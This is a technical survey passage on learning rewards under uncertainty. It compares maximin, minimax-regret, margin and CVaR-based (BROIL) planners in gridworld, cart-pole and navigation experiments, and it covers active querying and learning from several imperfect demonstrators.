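Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds they call Lavaland. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map is 5 percent lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio. The robot samples weight vectors from its posterior and plans for the worst case among them.

In the first version, the robot has a feature for lava but no information about that feature's weight. The second version has two sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Training gave no reason to trust one sensor more, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify. In the last two versions, the robot has no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. Alice's proxy is either a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of known terrain or a score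 based on a classifier that recognizes only dirt, grass and target.

The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the first two versions and did about as well with the linear function. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target before the robot evaluated it.

The experiment measured only how often a robot entered lava. It gives good evidence that the method keeps a robot off unfamiliar terrain, but none about how much longer the routes become or what the robot misses by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

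### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The supplement to the paper compares two ways of applying the worst case. The adversary can pick one reward for the whole trajectory ξ, or a new one at every step:

whole trajectory: max over ξ of [ min over w of w·φ(ξ) ]

each step: max over ξ of the sum over t of [ min over w of w·φ(s_t) ].

Suppose a path crosses one cell of ice and one of mud. Under one sampled reward, the ice carries a penalty of 4 and the mud none, and under another the penalties are reversed. The path's total penalty is 4 under either reward, so a robot that computes the worst case over whole trajectories prefers it to a detour with a penalty of 6. A robot that computes the worst case at each step counts 4 for each cell, or 8 in total, and takes the detour. Huang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step planning of this kind may be too pessimistic, and their own method applies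 one reward to the whole problem.

Step-by-step planning was nevertheless substantially more robust in Lavaland, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the limited number of samples. Suppose three terrains are unknown, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of a severe penalty in any sample. Step-by-step planning can account for all three penalties if each appears in at least one sample, which has about a 68 percent chance of happening with 20 samples. Planning for whole trajectories needs all three to appear in the same sample, which has only about a 2 percent chance. The extra pessimism of step-by-step planning thus compensates for worst cases missing from the samples.

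An arbitrary zero point can decide a worst-case choice, as it did on the two routes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare each trajectory with a deliberate reference. They tried three, which closely resemble the three rules for choosing a policy:

| Reference | Effect on the robot | Similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the start state | Tries to stay where it is when rewards are very uncertain | worst-case return, with the start state worth 0 |
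| Average features from training | Tries to reproduce the features it would have seen in training | margin over the demonstrator |
| Logarithm of the summed exponentials of all trajectories' returns | Prefers trajectories that do well compared with the alternatives under each reward | minimax regret |

The last reference is a smoothed version of the best available return. If only two trajectories exist, with returns of 10 and 0, the reference is 10.00005. Subtracting it from the return gives roughly the negative of the regret, although the reference also rises when there are many good trajectories.

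The training features worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the two maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a trajectory like those available in training. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. A target environment with no routes like those in training would be a harder test of the training features.

### Computing the maximin policy from demonstrations

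Huang and colleagues start from a demonstrator and use no probabilities. Their reward set, the consistent reward polytope, is the slack-based set introduced earlier, with weights between −1 and 1. Every policy contributes an inequality, so the full list is far too long to write out, but testing one weight vector is easier. The algorithm solves the MDP for those weights and compares the best policy with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator falls short by more than ε, the weights are outside the set, and the best policy supplies an inequality that they violate. This test is a separation oracle, a procedure that either accepts a point or returns an inequality the point violates.

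The algorithm also needs a separation oracle for the set of attainable feature expectations. Maximizing w·μ over that set is the same as solving the MDP under w, and by a classic theorem, any efficient method for maximizing linear functions over such a set can be used to build the oracle. The ellipsoid method can then find the maximin point. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution, tests the centre, and uses each violated inequality to cut away part of the ellipsoid. Huang and colleagues' polynomial-time result relies on this method.

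The exact method is slow, because each step of one ellipsoid search requires another. Their faster algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, plays a repeated game in which each round has two moves:

1. The apprentice adds up all the weights chosen so far, adds random noise, and computes the optimal policy for the total.
2. The adversary adds up the feature expectations of all the policies so far, adds random noise, and picks the weights in W that give the total its lowest return.

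After T rounds, the apprentice draws one of the T policies with equal probability. With k features and a probability of at least 1 − 2ξ, its worst-case return is within

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

of the best possible. Syed and Schapire's algorithm would be impractical here because it updates a separate number for every corner of the reward set. Their sign-based set has one corner per feature, whereas this one can have exponentially many.

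The bound is loose at the scale of the experiments. For five features, 5,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of 4.8, although no weight exceeds 1. In practice, on a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took an ordinary desktop computer about 55 minutes. A version of the algorithm also works with an approximate MDP solver. Such a solver may accept weights slightly outside W, so this version shrinks them towards zero until the demonstrator's shortfall is back within ε.

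### From four terrains to five

In the main experiment, the demonstrator crossed a 10-by-10 grid with equal amounts of four terrains. The apprentice then had to reach a goal worth 10 on a 50-by-50 grid, where a fifth terrain covered 20% of the map. The known terrains were worth −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1 per cell, and the slack was 0.5. Over 100 runs, the maximin apprentice never entered the fifth terrain, and it used the other four in much the same proportions as the demonstrator. A comparison agent, which knew the four true rewards but had a random guess between −1 and 0 for the fifth, often crossed the new terrain. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maximin apprentice kept further away from the unknown terrain. It sometimes entered anyway, but much less often than the comparison agent.

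The fifth terrain, like the locked cellar in the cleaning robot's house, was out of the demonstrator's reach, so the worst value the adversary could choose for it was −1, the lowest weight Huang and colleagues allow. They assume this limit "WLOG" (without loss of generality), which is reasonable for the overall scale of the reward, but limiting an unseen terrain's weight relative to the known ones is a substantive assumption. At −1, the unseen terrain was twice as bad as the worst known terrain and ten times as bad as the best. A referee of Huang and colleagues' paper explained that the reason to avoid new features is that "they could be arbitrarily bad", but in the experiment they could be no worse than −1.

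Huang and colleagues also used only maps where the apprentice could reach the goal under every reward in W, so they left out cases where caution might stop it from arriving at all.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment uses a version of cart-pole, a standard control task in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 for every step it survives. They added a blue zone left of centre, worth −2 per step, and a yellow zone to the right, worth 2. Demonstrator A kept to the right with only the blue zone present, and demonstrator B also favoured the right with only the yellow zone.

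The apprentice then had to balance the pole with both zones present. After learning from A alone, it stayed in a narrow strip slightly right of centre and avoided both zones. After learning from both A and B, it moved over a wider range that extended further right. B had spent time in the yellow zone, which it would not have done if the zone were very harmful, so its demonstration ruled out the reward functions that had kept the apprentice out of that zone.

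This is good evidence that the method can combine demonstrations from different environments. A step in the yellow zone earned a reward of 3 instead of 1, but the apprentice that had learned only from A avoided the zone.

### What avoidance costs on a longer drive

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, measured path length as well as avoidance. A person drove a simulated ground robot along asphalt in an area with no mud, and the robot then had to navigate a village with mud. Standard inverse reinforcement learning learned a weight of −0.30 for grass but left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

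Ellis and colleagues instead calculated probabilities for 64 rewards, with each terrain worth −2, −1, 0 or 1. Their method gives a terrain the lowest value if its weight is uncertain enough, and the average value otherwise. The table shows results for the version with a uniform prior, averaged over five runs per route.

| Route | Share of path in mud, standard | Share in mud, cautious | Path length, standard | Path length, cautious |
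|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

Avoiding the mud did not lengthen the third route but made the second one 63 percent longer. Whether the extra distance was worthwhile depends on how bad the mud was, and Ellis and colleagues simply assume it was bad.

The assumed values decided much of the result in advance. The uncertainty about mud was just below the threshold for using the lowest value, so the robot used mud's average value, −0.69. The four allowed values average −0.5, so a terrain with no evidence for or against it starts with a penalty. At a slightly stricter threshold, mud and grass would both have received −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer the grass it knew.

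### Four unknown cells

All three rules can be compared in a smaller example. Suppose the apprentice's direct route crosses four cells of unseen terrain, each worth between −1 and 1, and a detour around them carries a penalty of 2. The routes are otherwise equal, so if each cell is worth u, crossing returns 4u and the detour returns −2.

Crossing could return as little as −4, so a maximin apprentice takes the detour, which returns −2. A minimax-regret apprentice that must choose a single route crosses, because its largest regret is then 2 rather than 6. If u is −1, crossing returns 2 less than the detour. If u is 1, crossing returns 4, which is 6 more than the detour. An apprentice that can randomize crosses with probability 0.75, which lowers its largest regret to 1.5.

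The answer changes with the lower bound:

| Lowest value of a cell | Maximin choice | Largest regret if it crosses | Largest regret if it detours | Minimax regret: probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | cross | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| −1 | detour | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| −2 | detour | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| −10 | detour | 38 | 6 | 0.14 |

In the last row, a minimax-regret apprentice that must pick one route takes the detour. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which studies treatment choice, gives the general rule for deterministic choices: act if the highest and lowest possible gains from acting add up to more than zero. The gain from crossing ranges from −2 to 6 in the original case and from −38 to 6 when the lower bound is −10. With the upper bound at 1, the single-route minimax-regret choice switches at a lower bound of −2, and the maximin choice switches at −0.5.

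The upper bound matters just as much for minimax regret, as it did with the spare unit. If a designer who has set the lower bound at −10 also raises the upper bound to 10, the largest regret is 42 for detouring and still 38 for crossing. The apprentice therefore crosses again, even though each cell's reward might be −10. A maximin apprentice still takes the detour.

The margin rule agrees with maximin here. The demonstrator's feature expectations include none of the unseen terrain, so the demonstrator's return is the same for every u, and subtracting it lowers both routes' scores equally. If the weights of the known terrains are also uncertain, the subtraction can change the choice, but only because of uncertainty about those weights.

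This agreement depends on measuring the demonstrator's return in its own environment. If the designer instead runs the demonstrator's policy on the new map, the policy goes straight across and its return is 4u. Crossing then has a margin of 0 and the detour has a worst-case margin of −6, so the margin rule favours crossing even though the designer has learned nothing new about the terrain.

The reference points from Lavaland also lead to different choices here. Using the training features as the reference favours the detour, because they contain no unseen terrain. With the smoothed best return as the reference, and only these two routes available, the worst-case score is −2.13 for crossing and −6.00 for the detour, so the robot crosses.

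### When caution is worth its price

The case for avoidance is strongest when losses have no limit but gains do. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that faces a series of situations and in each one either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They measure performance by accumulated regret but still find caution necessary. If the situations vary widely enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They defend the unequal limits because one action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. If neither gains nor losses had a limit, they note, the agent could only guess.

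Liaw and Plaut also prove that when every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per round falls towards zero, since an agent that always abstains may miss a gain each time. Their own algorithm achieves this for situations drawn from any fixed distribution. It explores only when a situation is fairly familiar, and it assumes that reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. On a map, the same assumption would let a designer give terrain that resembles dirt a narrower reward range than terrain that resembles nothing seen before. That seems easier to defend than a single range for all unknown terrain.

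Michaelcohen makes a broader case for pessimism, based on an agent designed with Marcus Hutter. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, evaluates each policy under the worst of them, and can hand control to a human mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody has defined which events are bad. It also eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better. Shah doubts that a method with no knowledge of human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques.

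*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) found the opposite problem, overcaution, in 12-by-12 gridworlds. Liampas compared planning for the worst sampled reward in each state with subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance. The best of the four planners he tried subtracted the variance once. Even this planner took very safe routes while the reward was still uncertain, and it collected much less reward than one that maximized expected reward. Agents that planned for the worst of 100 samples, or subtracted 100 times the variance, tended to stay near their starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

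Whether the apprentice crosses the four unknown cells depends on the size of the penalty. If all values of u between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the variance is 1/3. Subtracting it once per cell makes the four cells count as −1.33 in total, so the apprentice crosses, but subtracting it 100 times per cell makes them count as −133.

The evidence for minimax regret from the mouse mazes doesn't show that the apprentice should cross, either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training supplies a reliable reward even in the rare mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. An apprentice facing unseen terrain has no such reward to learn from, so its regret depends on the range of rewards someone has assumed.

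Asking for more information may be better than crossing or avoiding unfamiliar terrain. In Liampas's experiments, the cautious planner's losses disappeared once answers to queries identified the reward, even when he kept adding new features. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and performs nearly as well as the mentor while gradually needing less help. Demonstrator B had a similar effect in the cart-pole task by showing that the yellow zone was safe.

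Such help is worth much less under maximin than under minimax regret. Suppose the apprentice can give up some reward to learn u before choosing a route. The worst answer is that each cell is worth −1. The apprentice then takes the detour and gets −2, which it could have guaranteed without asking, so under maximin it should give up nothing. Under minimax regret, it should give up as much as 1.5, because once it knows u, its only regret is the reward it gave up. With a lower bound of −10, this limit rises to about 5.2.

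## One demonstration that leaves a cost unclear

The cautious planners in Lavaland and in Liampas's gridworlds had probabilities for the possible rewards, but the worst-case rule used them only to decide which rewards to sample. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the probabilities in the decision itself. Their method, BROIL, lets the designer adjust how cautious it is. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum can risk being wrong about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

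### A tail average over the posterior

Brown and colleagues get the probabilities from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior over rewards and assumes that the demonstrator usually takes good actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator then chooses a with probability

exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

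where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions, and then by the prior, gives the posterior up to a constant. The slack-based sets described earlier either include a reward or exclude it. A posterior instead makes a reward less likely the worse the demonstrator's actions look under it.

Each policy now has a distribution of returns, with one return for each possible reward. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α of cases, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 percent. If the four unknown cells from the last section are each worth u, and all values of u between −1 and 1 are equally likely, then u averages −0.95 in the worst 5 percent of cases and crossing has a CVaR of −3.8. The detour always returns −2, so its CVaR is also −2.

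BROIL combines this tail average with the ordinary average:

max over π of [ λ E[ψ(π, w)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, w)] ].

Here ψ is the policy's score under the reward weights w, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the apprentice maximizes its average score, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. Crossing the four cells returns 0 on average, so with α = 0.95 the combined score for crossing is −3.8(1 − λ). The apprentice crosses once λ exceeds about 0.47.

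A simpler measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the tail, so it doesn't depend on how bad the returns beyond that edge are. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance that each cell is worth −1,000, crossing's value at risk would stay at about −3.6, while its CVaR would fall from −3.8 to about −84. Brown and colleagues add that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, whereas optimizing CVaR leads to a convex problem.

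*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as an expected value under a worst-case change to the probabilities. In BROIL, the adversary may reweight the sampled rewards, but each reward's weight must stay between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) times its probability. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 10.5 times the probability. Because return is linear in the reward, the apprentice is in effect using maximin over a smaller reward set, made up of the averages this reweighting can produce. At λ = 1, the set contains only the mean reward.

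The margin rule is less constrained with this smaller set. In the two-route example, it always chose the demonstrator's top route because W always contained a reward under which that route was best. If w1 and w2 are equally likely, the bottom route has an average margin of 5 and a worst-case margin of −10. An apprentice that maximizes BROIL's objective with α = 0.95 therefore takes the bottom route when λ exceeds 2/3.

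### Two scores and one linear program

For a list of sampled rewards with probabilities p_i and scores ψ_i, CVaR equals

max over σ of [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σ p_i max(0, σ − ψ_i) ].

The best σ lies at the edge of the tail, and the sum measures how far the tail scores fall below it. Brown and colleagues add this formula to the usual linear program for an MDP, along with one variable for σ and one for each sample's shortfall. On a grid of 3,600 states, solving the enlarged program took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to obtain the samples.

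The designer can score a policy by its return or by its margin over the demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues call "baseline regret". At λ = 1 both scores lead to the same policies, because the demonstrator's average return is a constant. Below λ = 1 they can differ, because the rewards in the tail of the margin may differ from those in the tail of the return.

Regret against the best available policy could be a third score in the same linear program, because the sampler already solves the MDP for each sampled reward.

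### A shortcut through red

Brown and colleagues' main experiment uses a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The cost of each colour is unknown. A single demonstration stays on white cells and ends at the exit, which suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good. It does not show what to do in the top right, where the quickest way out crosses red cells.

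The experiment used 2,000 weight vectors drawn from the posterior, each scaled to length 1. With α set to 0.95, the tail contains 100 samples. It compared BROIL with LPAL, the linear program for the margin rule, and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the apprentice's actions as random as possible.

| Method | Behaviour |
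|---|---|
| BROIL, return, λ = 0 | takes a shortcut through the red cell at the far right |
| BROIL, margin, λ = 0 | avoids red completely |
| BROIL, margin, larger λ | becomes more willing to cross red |
| BROIL, either score, λ = 1 | takes a shortcut through red cells |
| LPAL | avoids red, but acts very randomly and can be slow to leave |
| Maximum entropy | acts very randomly, sometimes crossing red and sometimes moving away from the exit |

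The apprentices in the first two rows are both as cautious as BROIL allows, yet the one that considers only its own return crosses a cell that the demonstrator gave it some reason to avoid.

To avoid choosing one true reward, Brown and colleagues evaluated every policy under all 2,000 sampled rewards and sorted the results from worst to best. The return version's returns varied least across rewards. The margin version's returns followed the demonstrator's more closely, and its worst margins were better than the return version's. Both versions clearly outperformed LPAL and maximum entropy.

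BROIL's win was partly guaranteed, because it optimizes the average and the tail over these same samples, so no other policy could beat its whole range of solutions on those two measures. The comparison does show that the other methods do considerably worse. Brown and colleagues also altered LPAL to allow weights of either sign, so their version tries to match the demonstrator on every feature. An apprentice starting near the exit may then have to linger on white cells to reach the demonstrator's total. If the designer had declared both colours to be costs, the apprentice would have had no reason to linger under the original LPAL.

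In one state, the return version chooses a different action from the demonstrator. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) suspected that two actions were equally good there. The published paper instead attributes the difference to β, which was 10. At that value, the posterior still gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator made a mistake. With a much larger β, the return version copies all the demonstrated actions.

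### Why the margin version avoids red

A smaller example reproduces the effect. Suppose the shortcut crosses three white cells and one red, the detour crosses six white cells, and the demonstrator crossed six white cells from its own starting point. Under one possible reward, both colours cost 0.7 per cell; under the only other, white costs 0.1 and red costs 1. If each reward has a probability above 5 percent, CVaR at α = 0.95 is the worst case. The table ignores discounting.

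| Route | Return if both cost 0.7 | Return if white costs 0.1 and red 1 | Worst-case return | Worst-case margin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Detour | −4.2 | −0.6 | −4.2 | 0 | 1.4 |

For an apprentice that scores its own return, the main danger is that white cells have a high cost, so it tries to cross as few cells as possible and will cross one red cell to avoid three white ones. Brown and colleagues likewise explain that the return version has to guard against samples in which white cells have a high cost and red cells only a slightly higher one.

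Under the margin, expensive white cells are no longer a danger on the detour, because they cost the demonstrator just as much, so the detour's margin is 0 whatever white costs. Red costs do not cancel, because the demonstrator never entered a red cell, and the apprentice can do worse than the demonstrator only by crossing red. Measuring against the demonstrator therefore makes this apprentice more cautious about red.

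The margin version does not make the apprentice more cautious in every sense. If both colours cost 0.7, the detour returns 1.4 less than the shortcut, but the margin version does not penalise this loss because the demonstrator would have incurred it too. Minimax regret counts the full loss, so its policy takes the shortcut with probability 2/3, which limits the largest regret to about 0.47.

The cancellation also depends on how many white cells the demonstrator crossed. If the demonstrator had crossed four or fewer, an apprentice that scores margins and chooses a single route would take the shortcut. The detour's extra white cells would have no counterpart in the demonstration, so their uncertain cost would count against the detour. No cancellation occurred on the unseen terrain in the last section because the demonstrator's return was certain.

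White's cost is uncertain partly because of how Brown and colleagues scale the weights. With two features, the best policies depend only on the ratio between the two costs. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives white a higher cost when the two colours cost nearly the same. Suppose the designer instead fixes the cost of white at 1, so that red costs either 1 or 10. The shortcut then returns −4 or −13, and the detour returns −6 under both rewards. The return version now takes the detour too, so the two versions no longer differ.

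### From a table of states to continuous tasks

BROIL can also use a prior without any demonstration. Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory whose machines pass through four stages of wear. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows as the machine ages. Without a demonstrator, only the return version applies. They used 2,000 samples and α = 0.99, so the tail contained the worst 20.

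At λ = 1 the policy never replaces anything. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always does so in the fourth. Intermediate values reduce expected return slightly but greatly improve the tail.

The linear program requires a table of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) remove both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* by training the policy through trial and error. In each round they run the current policy, score those runs under every sampled reward, and find which rewards are in the tail. They then adjust the policy slightly to raise its score, giving extra weight to the tail rewards. Sampling more rewards requires more computation but no more runs.

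In one of their tests, an agent moves a cart along a track and receives a reward of b times the cart's distance to the right of the centre. The possible values of b are −1, −0.8 and so on up to 0.2, all equally likely. Moving left is better on average, but more cautious settings keep the cart near the centre, where the return is 0 whatever b is. Each of the seven values has a probability of about 14 percent, so CVaR at α = 0.95 would equal the worst case here. The centre is a much worse choice when measured by regret. If the cart could hold any position, the minimax-regret position would be two-thirds of the way from the centre to the left end, where the largest possible regret is a third of what it is at the centre.

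Caution helped more in a task where a robot had to collect trash on white ground and stay out of grey areas. The robot learned from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations, which left it unclear whether being on white ground was good in itself. Under the posterior mean, the reward for being on white ground was about as high as the reward for collecting trash, and an apprentice that maximized this mean collected 1.6 pieces per run. The cautious apprentice collected 8.4, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Many of the sampled rewards gave white ground a negative value, so staying there without collecting anything scored badly under the worst of these rewards.

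In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, and sometimes an area that no demonstration had entered was in its way. The mean reward happened to be positive in this area. The apprentice that maximized the mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps there on average, compared with 1.7 for the cautious one. Both spent roughly half of their time at the target.

These are the best results so far for caution in continuous tasks, but Javed and colleagues report them for the best λ they tried, which was 0.8 for the trash robot and 0.3 for the Atari game Boxing. An apprentice that never sees the true reward could not select λ that way. Training also became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. The worse tail result came from the training, since an exact solution at λ = 0 has the highest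 possible CVaR.

### What the tail average can miss

BROIL needs a posterior over reward functions, and a wrong one can make the apprentice take too much risk or too little. One NeurIPS referee considered a misspecified prior the key issue, and another asked for evidence of how the method performs with a wrong reward distribution. The problem is worst for features that the demonstrator avoided. A demonstration that stays on white cells reveals little about how much worse red cells are, so that estimate depends largely on the prior and the scaling.

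Even a correct posterior doesn't guarantee an acceptable return under every reward in the set. Suppose one policy returns 0 under every reward, while another returns 5 under 99 percent of them and −15 under the rest. The second policy averages 1 over its worst 5 percent of cases, so an apprentice maximizing CVaR at α = 0.95 picks it despite the possible return of −15. Sampling can also miss a disastrous reward. If that reward has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 14 percent chance that none of 2,000 independent samples includes it. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

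CVaR is also only one of several compromises between the mean and the worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study language models trained with learned estimates of what people prefer. They replace an uncertain reward r with

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

which approaches the mean when τ is large and the lowest possible reward when τ is small. If r follows a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. This resembles Liampas's rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance, and Hahami and colleagues show how that rule can go wrong. A large enough multiple pushes the score below every reward in the sample, which no set of probabilities could justify. Subtracting the variance 100 times, for example, made the four unknown cells count as −133, although they can never return less than −4. CVaR cannot fall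 below the lowest sampled return. Hahami and colleagues suggest it for cases where extreme rewards are fairly common and the exponential formula becomes unstable, but they warn that any such correction is only as informative as the posterior behind it.

These methods used to be limited to small problems because the usual sampler for the posterior solves an MDP at every step. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a distribution over the optimal values Q*, from which the rewards can be calculated directly. It presents the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels, with tests on tasks that included two Atari games. But the network's uncertainty is trained only where there is data, so the paper recommends adding data from places the demonstrator did not visit, such as the apprentice's own runs. An apprentice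 would need such data to judge the reward in the red cells.

### Asking until regret is probably small

An apprentice that can ask for another demonstration doesn't have to settle for a compromise. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the apprentice chooses the state in which each new demonstration begins. On the red and white grid, it could ask the demonstrator to start in the top right. The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is at most ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ.

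Regret is measured against the best available policy, as in minimax regret. With δ = 0, the condition would limit the regret under essentially every reward in the posterior. With δ = 0.1, it places no limit on the regret in the remaining tenth of cases, so it resembles value at risk more than CVaR.

To choose a starting state, the apprentice considers how much it might lose in each state by taking its current action instead of an alternative. It labels an action correct if it loses nothing, approximately correct if it loses less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. Losing less than ε(1 − γ) at every step keeps the total discounted loss below ε. The apprentice then requests the demonstration it expects to reveal most about these labels. It therefore has no reason to ask for the exact value of an action it already knows is best, much as Regan and Boutilier's planner left most rewards unexamined.

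Bajgar and colleagues prove that this process reaches the goal after a finite expected number of demonstrations. As long as no policy satisfies the condition, there is some state where the apprentice's action could well be right but could also be seriously wrong. The demonstrator would behave differently in these two cases, so watching it there provides at least a minimum amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty by that minimum gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion.

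The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. On 10-by-10 grids with random rewards and two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition with ε = δ = 0.1 after 50 single-action demonstrations, with zero true regret. The unweighted version was no better than rules that simply learn about the reward. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, an older rule by Brown and colleagues, which queries the state with the highest value at risk of regret, performed about as well.

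Older rules can still select poor questions. Suppose an agent chooses between +2 and −2 at a first junction and between +10 and −10 at a second, without knowing which option is which. One older rule selects the first junction, because the possible loss from there includes the loss at the second. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting at either junction, the answer lowers expected regret only from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second junction would lower it to 1. Another rule selects the state where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. On a grid with a jail cell where all actions are equally useless, it selected the jail every time, so the demonstrations provided no information. Bajgar and colleagues' rule found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

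The proof covers only finite tables of states and assumes that the apprentice knows β. If the demonstrator makes more mistakes than the assumed β implies, the apprentice treats each action as stronger evidence than it is and may stop asking while its regret is still large.

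## Several imperfect demonstrators, and rewards inferred from comparisons

An apprentice that cannot ask for another demonstration may still have recordings of several demonstrators, each of whom visited states the others did not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can shrink the reward set considerably. Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal demonstrator. Each of their demonstrators has its own declared slack ε_k, and W contains every reward r under which no demonstrator's regret exceeds its slack.

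A linear program can check all these conditions together by finding one upper bound on the best return under r such that each demonstrator's return is within that demonstrator's slack of the bound.

The top route earns 100 − 30λ and the bottom route earns 90, where λ is the share given to w2. A demonstrator who took the top route with a slack of 5 left every λ between 0 and 0.5 in the set. Suppose a second demonstrator takes the bottom route with a slack of 4. When λ is below 1/3, the bottom route earns 10 − 30λ less than the top route. This shortfall exceeds the slack of 4 when λ is below 0.2, so the new condition removes those values.

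Maximin still takes the bottom route. Minimax regret lowers the probability of the top route from 0.67 to 0.44, and its largest regret falls from 3.33 to 2.22. The margin rule now depends on whose return we subtract. It takes the top route if we subtract the first demonstrator's return, the bottom route if we subtract the second's, and each route half the time if we subtract their average.

A smaller reward set improves the guarantee but not necessarily the expected return under the true reward. If the true λ is 0.2, the top route is better by 4, and the minimax-regret apprentice's expected return drops from 92.67 to 91.78 after it watches the second demonstrator.

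### When a new demonstrator helps

Adding a condition either shrinks the set of rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's slack is below the demonstrator's largest regret over the current set. The bottom route's largest regret was 10, so a slack of 4 removed some rewards and a slack of 10 would have removed none.

They also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, the set must shrink whenever the new demonstrator's slack is below α/n. Under the reward that equals 1/n on each of the n pairs and zero elsewhere, all the earlier demonstrators are optimal but the new one loses α/n, which exceeds its slack and so removes that reward from the set.

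Unlike fitting a single reward to all the data, this approach is not affected by the number of bad demonstrators. For example, one demonstrator might nearly always pick the better of two actions, while many others always pick the worse one and declare the largest possible slack. Their conditions then exclude no rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that enough of these bad demonstrators can make a maximum-entropy method prefer the worse action, even if the method is told in advance which demonstrators are less reliable. They construct a similar failure for a method that learns from rankings.

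### What the demonstrators can recover

No number of demonstrators is enough to identify the true reward. Kim and colleagues instead aim to recover every reward under which π*, the optimal policy for the true reward, is also optimal. They assume that no declared slack excludes any of these rewards, and they measure the remaining mismatch by G, the largest regret of π* over W.

One of their bounds depends on the demonstrators' quality. If some mixture of the demonstrators has visit frequencies d and average slack ε, and π* has visit frequencies d*, then G is at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε. The mismatch is therefore small when the dataset includes one nearly optimal demonstrator.

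The other bound depends on coverage and doesn't require a good demonstrator. Suppose π* loses more than δ to the best policy under some reward. If a demonstrator does worse than π* by at least ε_k − δ under that reward, its regret exceeds ε_k and the reward is excluded. If this happens for every such reward, G is at most δ. The argument works only when demonstrators use most of their declared slack, so declaring more slack than they need weakens it. It also fails when all the demonstrators make the same mistake, because a reward function that rewards the mistake can remain in the set if none of them does worse than π* under it.

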